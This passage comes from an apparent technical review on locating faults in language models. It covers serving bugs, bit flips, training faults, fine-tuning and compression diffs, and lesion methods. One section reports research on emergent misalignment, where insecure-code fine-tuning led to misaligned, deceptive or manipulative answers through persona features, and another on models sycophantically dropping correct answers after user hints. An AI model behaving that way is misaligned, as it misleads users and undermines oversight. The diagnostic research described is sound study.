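The faults overlapped in time but affected different models and platforms at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

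Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred. Anthropic gives few details of how it traced the first two faults, but says that users' examples and patterns across different uses helped isolate the causes. It now tests for unexpected characters before each new deployment.

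The third fault was the hardest to find. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also masked a second bug. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. Engineers first saw its effects in Haiku 3.5. They eventually wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, after users reported problems with it. The engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the August change there as a precaution.

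These cases show that an error profile can be misleading. A wrong setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, and the result, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer, could look like a sign of a damaged representation of language. In the third fault, the best token could be lost after the network had computed the right probabilities. A lesion study of the network would not have found that bug, because no part of the network was damaged.

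Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a share w of requests reaches a faulty server, whose answers have the distribution F. All the answers together then have the distribution Q = (1 − w)P + wF, and their distance from the reference is

MMD(P, Q) = w² MMD(P, F)

When 16% of requests are affected (w = 0.16), the distance is about 1/39 of what it would be if every request were affected. When 0.8% are affected (w = 0.008), it is less than 1/15,000 of that value. A test of the whole service can therefore easily miss a serious fault in a small part of it, so operators should test each group of servers separately.

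An operator can test whether the weights are at fault by swapping the weights and the machine one at a time. If a copy of the suspect weights causes the same errors on a second machine that runs a healthy model correctly, the weights are probably damaged. If a fresh copy of the original weights causes errors on the first machine, something other than the weights is wrong with that machine. Anthropic's short program used the same logic by running one calculation on two kinds of processor.

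The operator should copy the weights from memory before restarting anything, because a restart normally loads a clean copy from storage, which removes a flipped bit and the evidence of where it was. If a defective memory cell caused the error, it may return after the restart, possibly in a different matrix.

### Finding the damaged layer with a reference model

If the weights are damaged, comparing activations can locate the damage much more precisely than comparing errors. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) tested this in *BitFlipScope* on two Llama models with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They flipped single bits in blocks (layers) 3, 5, 9 and 12 of the smaller model and 3, 9, 15 and 28 of the larger one.

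Their first method requires a reference model. Both models process the same input, and the researchers compare the residual streams after each layer ℓ using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction:

d_ℓ = 1 − cos(h_ℓ, h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ comes from the reference model and h′_ℓ from the damaged one. Before the damaged layer, both models do the same calculation, so d_ℓ should be zero apart from small numerical differences. It jumps at the damaged layer, and later layers pass the disturbance on. The first layer with an abnormal difference is therefore the damaged one. The researchers set the threshold for an abnormal difference by comparing the clean model with itself and taking the 99.9th percentile of the differences.

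They then searched within that layer. They compared the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts, looked for weight matrices that did not match those of the reference model, and compared individual weights only in those matrices. In one example, the similarity was 0.81 after layer 12 but only 0.38 at the output of the damaged up matrix inside that layer. The method located the fault in all eight layers, whether it was in an up, down, query, key or value matrix. Replacing the damaged matrix with a clean copy restored the model's original accuracy every time.

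This comparison avoids the main difficulty that Yang and colleagues faced. Lesions in different layers may cause the same wrong answers, but they first disturb the residual stream at different points. Karamat and colleagues did not test damage too mild to change any answers, but the method should also work there if the disturbance exceeds normal numerical differences. It is less useful after fine-tuning or compression. These can change nearly every layer, so the first difference no longer points to one damaged layer.

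### Finding the damaged layer without a reference model

The second method needs only the damaged model and a set of questions with known answers. It changes α, the strength of a layer's contribution, for one layer at a time. In the main experiments, α took eight values from 0.6 to 1.4, leaving out 1, the normal strength. For each layer, Karamat and colleagues added up how much the model's loss changed:

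BSS(ℓ) = Σ_α |Loss(ℓ, α) − Loss_base|

The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answers, and Loss_base is the damaged model's loss at normal strength. The layer with the highest Block Sensitivity Score is the most likely to be damaged.

To decide whether a score is high enough to indicate damage, they compare it with the median score of all the layers and divide the difference by a measure of the typical spread:

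z(ℓ) = (BSS(ℓ) − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. Suppose five layers have scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 8.0. The median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.1, so the last layer has a z-score of about 47. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, its z-score would be only 2, because the extreme value raises both. The researchers flag layers with z-scores above 6.

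The damaged layer had the highest score in all eight cases. In the smaller model, 64 questions were enough to identify it. No layer of the undamaged smaller model had a z-score above 3. The researchers also damaged two layers at once in the smaller model. They found the first, removed its contribution, repeated the test and found the second.

Silencing the damaged layer completely repaired much of the harm on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects:

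| Model | Intact | Damaged | Damaged layer silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

This lesion improved the model's performance, much as Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network recovered when they removed an overactive unit. The improvement is good evidence of where the damage is, because changing the strength of the other layers had little effect. The result would be easier to interpret if the researchers had also silenced the same layers in the intact models. If the smaller intact model also fell to 51%, the loss of the layer would explain all of the remaining ten-point drop.

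The direction of the change in loss may be more informative than its size. Training has already adjusted the strength of every layer, so strengthening or weakening a healthy layer should usually have little effect or increase the loss. In the damaged models, strengthening the faulty layer increased the loss and weakening it reduced the loss. The Block Sensitivity Score does not capture this difference because it uses absolute values. A healthy but essential layer that raised the loss by 0.5 at both α = 0.6 and α = 1.4 would get the same score as a damaged layer that lowered the loss by 0.5 at α = 0.6 and raised it by 0.5 at α = 1.4. Subtracting the loss at 0.6 from the loss at 1.4 would give 0 for the healthy layer and 1 for the damaged one.

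The main weakness of the experiments is that they did not test mild damage. Karamat and colleagues selected bits whose reversal would do great harm, and the damaged models were barely usable. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so a model with 3.2% accuracy has probably stopped giving valid answers to most questions. An operator would notice such a failure immediately, and one layer would probably stand out. If a fault lowered accuracy by only two points, its effect on the layer's score might be no larger than the normal differences between healthy layers.

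Eight successes is also a small sample. A method with a true success rate of only 69% would still succeed in all eight cases about 5% of the time, assuming the cases were independent. This calculation applies only to severe faults like the ones tested.

### Checksums and silent errors

A checksum could detect a flipped bit without any of these experiments. It is a short number calculated from a block of data, and changing even one bit of the data will almost certainly change it. An operator could store a checksum for every weight matrix before deployment and regularly recalculate them from the weights in memory. A mismatch would identify the changed matrix, even if the model's answers were unaffected.

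Karamat and colleagues argue that comparing all of a large model's weights with a clean copy and replacing those that differ is often impractical, because storage and networks limit how quickly an operator can read and restore saved copies, known as checkpoints. Some systems also save checkpoints in pieces or as a series of changes, and a checkpoint may itself be corrupt. Karamat and colleagues' method narrows the search first, so the operator needs to compare only a few matrices.

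This is a reasonable argument against transferring a whole checkpoint, but a weak one against stored checksums. Checksums take little space, and the operator can verify them without a second copy of the model. A dense model reads nearly all its weights whenever it generates a token, so reading them again once an hour should add little overhead. Repairing the damage requires clean data, but only for the matrix that failed the check.

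The researchers also overestimate how much computation their method saves. For an example transformer, they count about 16.8 million comparisons with their method and 1.88 billion with a full comparison of the weights. But their method looks for mismatches by hashing whole matrices, and they count each hash as one comparison even though it requires reading every weight in the matrix. They also leave out the computation needed to obtain the reference model's activations. An operator could avoid running the reference model during diagnosis by recording its activations for a few test prompts before deployment. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 16-bit numbers in its residual stream, this would take about 0.26 megabytes of storage per token.

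Checksums and activations are nevertheless useful for different faults:

| Fault | Checksums of the weights | Comparison of activations | Test of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | identify the matrix | identifies the layer, if the test prompts use that weight | detects a change, if the effect is large enough |
| Processor that miscalculates in one layer | find nothing | identifies the layer, if the error recurs during the test | detects a change, if the effect is large enough |
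| Faulty token selection after the last layer | find nothing | finds nothing | detects a change, if the error is common enough |
| Some requests sent to the wrong server | find nothing | finds nothing, unless it runs on that server | detects a change, if enough test requests reach that server |

Checksums are the better first test for flipped bits if the operator stored them in advance. Lesion tests become useful if the operator has no checksums, or if legitimate updates have made the stored ones obsolete. Lesion tests might also help when the weights are correct but the hardware miscalculates, though BitFlipScope's experiments covered only changed weights.

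Other methods build the check into the model. Karamat and colleagues describe one for image transformers that replaces the last bit of every weight with a parity bit, chosen so that the number of 1s is even. A single flipped bit makes the number odd, and the system then sets that weight to zero. Two flips in the same weight would go undetected because the number would still be even. Another method, LM-Fix, runs a fixed test input through a language model and compares the final activations with a stored record. According to Karamat and colleagues, it can miss flips that have little effect, and the test input may not activate some of the weights.

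It is uncertain how often operators need to find such damage. Karamat and colleagues created all their faults themselves and don't report how often bit flips occur naturally. A hardware error is silent if the machine returns a wrong result without crashing or giving a warning. Anthropic's compiler bug is evidence that a wrong calculation can go unnoticed in a large commercial service, but its cause was software. Without failure rates for real hardware, an operator can't calculate how likely a memory fault is compared with a bad software update.

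### Faults introduced during training

Some faults enter a model during fine-tuning. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents DEFault++, a system that diagnoses such faults from measurements made during training. It looks for programming and configuration mistakes, which may leave the model without a useful skill even when every memory chip works.

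In Diffusers, a software library for models that generate images, for example, a function combined the query, key and value matrices into a single matrix to save time, but left the originals in place. The fine-tuning software kept updating the originals, which the model no longer used. Training finished without error messages, and the only visible sign of a problem was that the model's behaviour had not changed.

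To train DEFault++, the researchers introduced faults into seven small transformers, each with at most 125 million parameters. The faults fell into 12 categories, such as attention masks, positional information and the feed-forward layer, divided further into 45 specific causes. The researchers fine-tuned each faulty model and a matching clean one with five random seeds. They kept a fault only if it made performance worse in all five pairs. A fault with no effect would pass this test by chance about 3% of the time. About two thirds of the 4,096 faults passed, and adding an equal number of normal runs gave a benchmark of 5,556 runs.

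For each run, DEFault++ summarises up to 1,705 measurements, including how widely attention spreads across tokens, how similar the query and key projections are, and how much each component's weights change. A neural network combines these using a map of how a fault in one component can affect others. It first detects whether there is a fault, then classifies the fault's category and finally its specific cause.

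The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct. Encoders are models such as BERT that analyse text, and decoders are models such as GPT-2 that generate it:

| Task | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| Name the category | 0.850 | 0.868 |
| Name the specific cause | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| Detect a fault, best earlier method | 0.566 | 0.702 |

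The map of the transformer's structure helped most with naming the category. Without it, the F1 score fell to 0.742 for encoders and 0.788 for decoders, and a random map was only slightly better than none. The order in which components affect one another therefore seems to help locate where a fault began, as it did when Karamat and colleagues compared activations layer by layer.

These scores would be lower in normal use, because half of the runs in the benchmark are faulty. For encoders, DEFault++ found 85% of the faults, but its reported precision implies false alarms on about 21% of normal runs. If one run in 20 were faulty, about 18% of its alarms would be correct for encoders and about 35% for decoders. The benchmark also excludes faults that did not consistently reduce performance, so it provides little evidence about mild ones.

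Faults from real software projects were harder to diagnose. Jahan and colleagues collected 20 and could reproduce 11. DEFault++ detected eight of the 11 and categorized all eight correctly, but it identified the right cause for only four. One of the failures arose only when the model reused stored keys and values while generating text, so measurements made during training did not capture it. Because DEFault++ relies on these measurements, it also can't diagnose a memory fault that occurs after deployment, though an operator could use it to check an update before releasing it.

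An approximate diagnosis can still help people repair a fault. In a study of DEFault++, 21 people each worked on four debugging problems, two with a diagnosis from the tool and two without. They chose the correct repair 83.3% of the time with a diagnosis and 57.1% of the time without one. In three of the four problems, DEFault++ named the right category but the wrong cause, yet participants still chose correctly more often with its diagnosis (26 out of 33 times) than without it (16 out of 30).

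## Can lesion methods show what fine-tuning or compression has changed?

Fine-tuning and compression may change every layer, so an operator can no longer use the first difference in activations to decide where to look. Many of the differences may also be unrelated to the behaviour she wants to explain.

### Why a shift is harder to locate than a loss

A network that loses an ability makes measurable errors, but one whose behavior has shifted may do something different equally well. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs. One earned a reward for every program that passed tests with small inputs, the other only for programs that passed the full set of tests. On hard problems, the first model's programs more often ran out of time or memory, and the second's more often gave wrong answers. Both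 solved about the same share of the problems, so accuracy would not show which reward a model had received.

The size of the weight changes is a poor guide to where the behaviour changed. Between the two programming models, the squared difference in weights was almost the same in each of layers 2 to 63. In other models, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that the last layers changed most (*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*). But the layers that change most are not necessarily the ones where training helps most. When they fine-tuned only the middle layers, a model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when they applied the same method to all layers.

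An update usually makes some changes that its developers wanted and some that they did not. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) examined 14 combinations of model and training task, and in 13 of them performance collapsed on at least one other benchmark. Restoring all the old weights would repair the damage but also remove the new skill.

### Exchanging parts between two models

Researchers can test a suspected component by exchanging it between the earlier and the later model. The test has two directions:

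- Put the earlier component into the later model. If the old behaviour returns, the change in that component was necessary for the new behaviour.
- Put the later component into the earlier model. If the new behaviour appears, the change was sufficient.

An exchange is a lesion with an unusual replacement. Zeroing a component removes everything it does, whereas exchanging it removes only what training changed.

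Suppose an earlier model ends 10% of its answers with a question and a later one ends 80% that way. With these invented numbers, the two tests could give the following results for one layer:

| What produces the change | Later layer in earlier model | Earlier layer in later model |
|---|---|---|
| This layer alone | 80% | 10% |
| This layer and another, and both are needed | 10% | 10% |
| This layer or another, and either is enough | 80% | 80% |
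| All 20 layers equally | 12% | 77% |
| Other layers only | 10% | 80% |

Both tests fail when the change is spread across the network. A change from 10% to 80% raises the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from −2.20 to 1.39. If each of 20 layers contributes equally, one layer accounts for only 3.58/20 = 0.18. Exchanging it moves the rate from 10% to 12% in one direction and from 80% to 77% in the other. With 100 answers per test, chance could easily produce differences this small, so the layer would look uninvolved. Exchanging ten layers at once would give 40% in both directions, so it helps to exchange groups as well as single components.

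Zheng and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between their two programming models. Exchanging the first and last 16 of the 64 layers had little effect on how often programs ran out of time or memory. Exchanging the middle 32 transferred the whole difference between the models, and exchanging just eight of those transferred about half. The combined models remained competent, solving 32.8–37.4% of the hard problems. Although the weights had changed almost evenly across the layers, the change in behaviour depended mainly on the middle ones.

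Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when a user writes something like "I think the answer is B." They tested the common explanation that training with human feedback teaches models to agree. When they copied some of the original weights of the attention heads most involved into a model that had completed this training, it gave in about as often as before. Fine-tuning the original model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such a hint, was enough to make it give in within a chat, apparently by activating a mechanism that already existed.

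The final stage of training, which used reinforcement learning, then made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues took the models from before and after this stage and ran each with the other's attention weights (the A_ij that determine which positions a head reads from) in six middle layers. When the hint was a suggested answer, this moved each model's behaviour 61–73% of the way to the other's in both model families tested.

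Their first controls were less convincing because, in one family, some random sets of six layers moved behaviour just as far. These sets all included layer 17, which contains an important head further along the same pathway. The researchers then made a rule excluding layer 17 from new controls, and all 20 new random sets in each family moved behaviour by less than 30% of the difference. The revised controls support their explanation, although they noticed the problem only after seeing the first results.

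### Exchanging weights or activations

A component can behave differently after training even if its own weights have not changed, because it receives different input. Swapping activations between the original and changed models may therefore implicate a component that only passes on a change from earlier in the network.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two kinds of exchange in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before and after instruction tuning. One task was to follow a request to write in capital letters. Exchanging activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while exchanging weights pointed to feed-forward units in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly impaired the tuned model, but transferring them to the original model gave it little of the skill. The feed-forward units had larger effects both when removed and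 when transferred. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads collect and route a signal that these units help produce.

An operator who wants to reverse an update should probably exchange weights, since those are what the update changed. Doing this for every unit in a 13-billion-parameter model took Sun and colleagues about 20 days of computing on three graphics cards. An estimate based on gradients took 28 seconds, but only about half of its top 1,000 units were also in the full test's top 1,000.

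### Parts that depend on their surroundings

A later component may work only with the other components that changed alongside it. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures this dependence by dividing a network into early and late layers and running all four combinations of old and new halves. Let Y be the score of the token that the later model prefers minus the score of the one the earlier model prefers. The effect of the new late layers is

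Δ_old = Y(old early, new late) − Y(old early, old late)

in the old model, and

Δ_new = Y(new early, new late) − Y(new early, old late)

in the new one. Δ_old is the test of sufficiency and Δ_new the test of necessity. Their difference, C = Δ_new − Δ_old, is the same kind of interaction that distinguishes redundant components from independent ones. It is zero if the late layers work equally well in either model and positive if they depend on the new early layers.

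In OpenMath2, a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, the fine-tuned late layers had an effect of 3.43 on mathematical prompts when they followed the original early layers and 3.28 when they followed the fine-tuned ones, so their effect hardly depended on the change in the early layers. In five pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the average effect was 0.76 with the original early layers and 2.44 with the tuned ones. Putting only the tuned late layers into the original model would therefore have shown less than a third of their effect in the tuned model.

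Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as reversed text. One model in each pair was asked for the format in ordinary language, and the other with an invented code such as "DAX". After training, all the models used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, but C was higher in the models trained on the codes, by 5.56 in one family and 4.18 in the other. Two updates can therefore produce the same answers while dividing the work differently between early and late layers, so testing those answers can't distinguish them.

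Exchanges can also break a model. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), restoring the original first four layers of fine-tuned models reduced their scores to 22 or less on four of five datasets, while restoring any group of middle layers left the scores between 53 and 60. The paper concludes that the lowest layers are the most important for preserving the models' behaviour. But the scores may have collapsed only because the old layers no longer fit the rest of the network. An exchange is good evidence of where a change is only if the old behaviour returns, which a drop in the score does not establish.

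Some layers may also look important regardless of the update. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) ranked layers by how much the loss changed when the original layer replaced the fine-tuned one. The rankings were similar for different training datasets, which suggests that they reflected the original model more than the update. Lesion network mapping has a similar weakness, because its maps for different disorders can all resemble the brain's general pattern of connectivity. A sensible control is to repeat the replacement with an unrelated update to the same model, and treat a layer as informative only if it stands out more for the update under investigation.

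### Comparing models through learned features

Layers and heads may be too coarse for finding out what an update changed, and single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into more specific features. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation h from a few of them:

h ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j + b

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, f_j is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. On any given token, f_j is zero for most features. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. They test this interpretation by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream or removing it, which is called steering.

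Two autoencoders trained on two models produce two dictionaries, which somebody then has to match. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single activation f_j but two directions, d_j^old and d_j^new:

h_old ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^old + b_old
h_new ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^new + b_new

A feature appears to be new if its direction has near-zero length in the old model but substantial length in the new one. If the lengths are about equal, the two models appear to share the feature.

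Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these apparently new features were not new. The original crosscoder keeps its dictionary sparse with a penalty on the lengths of the directions, multiplied by the feature's activation. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the new model and 0.3 in the old one, and its activation is 1. For a penalty of λ per unit of length, training would choose the length u that minimises

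(0.3 − u)² + λu

in the old model, which gives u = 0.3 − λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the length in the old model is 0, while the same calculation for the new model gives 0.7. The feature now looks exclusive to the new model, although the old one has it at almost a third of the strength.

Another artefact arises when the crosscoder describes the same information with different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features with identical directions, one listed as exclusive to the old model and the other to the new one. A reader of the dictionary would wrongly think training had destroyed one representation and created another.

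To detect both artefacts, the researchers take a supposedly new feature and look for the multiple β of it that best fits the old model's activations:

β_old = argmin_β Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_j^new − h_old(x)‖²

They calculate β_new in the same way and divide β_old by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In a comparison of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 before and after chat training, the original crosscoder listed 3,176 features as new, but most of them failed versions of this test. The problem almost disappeared with BatchTopK, a training method that keeps only the most active features in each batch and does not penalise the lengths directly.

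Minder and colleagues then added features from the new model to the old model's activations and ran the result through the new model's remaining layers. They measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the new model's own. With BatchTopK, they ranked the 3,176 features most specific to the new model. Over the first nine tokens they measured, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6%. Adding all the dictionary's features closed 78% of the gap over these tokens and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. Anyone who relies only on the dictionary could therefore miss much of what training changed.

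A more basic difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now activates in different situations. They also paid little attention to features that exist only in the old model, which would matter most in a search for lost representations.

Later work has confirmed that the choice of method affects what looks new. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a follow-up experiment in which a different way of calculating the penalty produced no exclusive features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a method that reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models, and tests it on ten models fine-tuned to have a specific, known quirk. The method found a relevant feature in all ten, and steering confirmed the feature's effect. One earlier method succeeded on six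 models and BatchTopK on at most five. BatchTopK had worked for broad chat training but was thus much less reliable for narrow changes.

Two models can also be compared without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts one model's activations from the other's and uses the unembedding matrix to find which tokens the difference makes more likely. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) exchanged activations between an earlier and a later model along selected directions. Transferring the circular patterns that the researchers' theory had singled out raised the earlier model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Transferring the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered 91–94% of the later model's performance, so the change was concentrated in a few directions other than those of the circular patterns.

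### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most informative control, in which they trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it. The misbehaviour also depended on what the examples implied about their author.

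Misbehaviour in many unrelated areas suggests a common cause, as a group of symptoms does in a patient, but the pattern alone fits several explanations. Training might have weakened many separate representations of good conduct, or strengthened one representation that affects behaviour in all those areas.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a set of features in the models that represent types of character. One, called the "toxic persona" feature, was particularly influential. Adding it made a model misbehave more, and suppressing it made a misaligned model misbehave less. These interventions are the two halves of an exchange test, applied to a feature instead of a layer. The researchers could also use the feature's activity to distinguish misaligned models from others, sometimes before tests of the models' answers revealed a problem.

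In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made models that had not been misaligned give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the other direction returned misaligned models to a nearly normal rate of such answers. Fine-tuning had strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features associated with the assistant role.

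Steering shows that a feature can produce or prevent the behaviour, but fine-tuning might still have worked in another way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this more directly by intervening during training. The researchers identified a few directions that represent personas in the original model. Removing them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The researchers repeated each intervention with random directions as a control.

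They also removed the persona directions from the weight gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, but this made almost no difference (26.6%). This is evidence against the idea that misbehaviour spreads only because the adjustments happen to lie in directions that also affect other behaviour. It fits better with the idea that examples of malicious code activate an existing representation of a malicious author, which then influences answers on every subject.

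The pattern of errors prompted this diagnosis and the control with the security course narrowed it, but the internal comparison identified the features and the interventions tested their role. A catalogue of lesions would probably have helped little on its own, because the change mostly strengthened something the network already had. Removing components from the original model would mainly show what happens without the persona features, whereas in the misaligned models those features were too strong.

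### Skills that are erased and skills that are unused

A fine-tuned model that can no longer perform a task may have lost the representation it needs or may have stopped using it. The difference matters for repair, because a model that still has the representation may need only a small adjustment to use it again.

Most early evidence suggested that the representation survives. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, models that became much worse at one type of story kept nearly all of the relevant information. The researchers compared their probe results with those from models that had seen this type of story in their original training and models that had not. They needed this comparison because a successful probe might have learned the distinction itself rather than found it in the model. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024)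 trained models on random labels until they stopped giving correct answers, but probes could still read the correct answers from the hidden states about as well as before.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests that this survival may be temporary. In its account, behaviour changes quickly as the outputs adapt to the new data, while random noise from the training updates slowly erodes the representation. Suppose, as an invented example, that behaviour decays as e^(−t/100) and the representation as e^(−t/10,000), where t is the number of training steps. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the behaviour remains but 95% of the representation does. After 20,000 steps, only about 14% of the representation remains. Studies that stop after brief fine-tuning would then find that skills survive, even if longer training would destroy them.

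*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) adds that recovery depends on what the model learned in place of the old facts. When the subjects of the new facts share a feature that predicts the answers, such as a type of product that predicts the type of manufacturer, the model learns the new facts faster, but the old ones may be harder to recover. The evidence comes from a deliberately simple model and one pretrained language model, so it is unclear how general this trade-off is.

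The exchange test could help separate the two kinds of loss. A researcher could feed the fine-tuned model's early activations into the original model's late layers. If the lost skill returned, the information must still be present in a form that the original layers can use, and the fault would lie in the fine-tuned model's late layers. If the skill didn't return, the information might be gone or might have changed format, and a probe or brief retraining could help determine which. Retraining needs a control too. A model that relearns a skill from 50 examples has probably retained something if a similar model that never had the skill needs 1,000, but not if the other model also needs 50.

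### Answers that flip under compression

Compression can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 60 of those wrong but 60 of the other 300 right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but 12% of its answers have flipped between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern across several compression methods and models. The compressed models were also significantly worse at open-ended writing tasks, even when their benchmark accuracy was similar.

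Near-ties can explain why compression flips some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Let m be the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival, and suppose compression changes this margin by δ. The answer flips between right and wrong when m and m + δ have opposite signs. A small δ can flip only questions with m close to zero, and the original model got some of these right and others wrong. Such flips do not imply that compression has damaged any particular skill.

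The types of question whose answers change between right and wrong may be more informative. If 40 of the 60 newly wrong answers are about chemistry but only five of the newly correct ones are, the model has probably become worse at chemistry. Unlike overall accuracy, an error profile that records changes by subject could detect this.

Even without compression, restarting a model or changing the batch size can flip some of its answers. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore subtract the number of flips caused by such changes from the number found after compression. If 4% of answers flip after compression and 1% flip after a restart, the excess is 3 percentage points.

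Counting flips also misses changes that are too small to alter an answer. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, compressed models that answer questions about images by storing each weight in four bits. Of 9,000 yes-or-no answers, 265 (about 3%) flipped. The researchers also compared the scores behind the answers with the scores the model produced when they replaced the image with an average one, a form of mean ablation. Compression could move the scores towards this lesioned state even when the answer stayed the same, which suggests that the compressed model was using the image less.

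This use of lesions is more promising than looking for one broken part, because the lesion serves as a point of comparison for a change that may affect the whole network. Saha and colleagues also identified which groups of weights caused the shift, then tried to choose which groups to keep at higher precision for each question. On 1,024 separate questions, this method did not outperform both controls with shuffled choices, so knowing where the shift came from did not yet give them a reliable way to correct it.

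## Why is lesion evidence weaker in large transformers?

In Hinton and Shallice's reading network, which had about 3,300 connections, lesions almost anywhere caused characteristic errors. In a model with billions of weights, many single lesions cause no visible errors, while a few cause total failure. Neither outcome reveals much about what the lesioned part normally does.

### When half a network is enough

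The surgery that left HM unable to form new memories removed tissue from both sides of his brain. Patients who lose the same tissue on only one side usually have much milder problems. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013) studied this difference in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, using small networks whose middle layer had two halves. The networks learned the names and appearance of 48 objects.

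To match a word to a picture, the network needs an object's name and its picture to produce similar activity in the middle layer. Let R_l and R_r be the shares of incoming connections that remain on the left and right. In the simplest version of the network, where activity flows in one direction only, damage has two effects on each half. It reduces the similarity of the two patterns in that half to R, on average, and it weakens the half's signal, so that the half counts for only R/(R_l + R_r) of the total. If the patterns were identical before the damage, their overall cosine similarity is therefore about

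(R_l² + R_r²) / (R_l + R_r)

| Share of all connections removed | All from one half | Equally from both halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing every connection on one side leaves the similarity at 1, because the damaged half produces no activity and the intact half determines the result. In simulations of a more realistic network, with connections that carry activity back and forth, losing one half completely had a fairly small effect, but losing 50% of each half almost destroyed the pattern of similarities between objects.

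Schapiro and colleagues tested whether each half duplicated information held in the other. They left units out of the similarity calculation, either all from one half or the same number spread over both. They found no reliable difference, so information was no more redundant between the halves than within them. In their explanation, one-sided damage is mild because the damaged half loses strength as well as accuracy.

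This protection disappears if damage makes a signal stronger. Suppose a fault makes one half's activity random but triples its strength. The calculation squares signal strengths, so the similarity falls to (1 × 1 + 9 × 0)/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

Something similar probably happens in transformers, because their components also add their outputs together, in the residual stream. For example, when Karamat and colleagues silenced a layer that contained a flipped bit, their damaged models regained most of the accuracy they had lost. A catalogue made only by deleting layers could therefore list a layer as fairly harmless even if corrupting it would severely damage the model.

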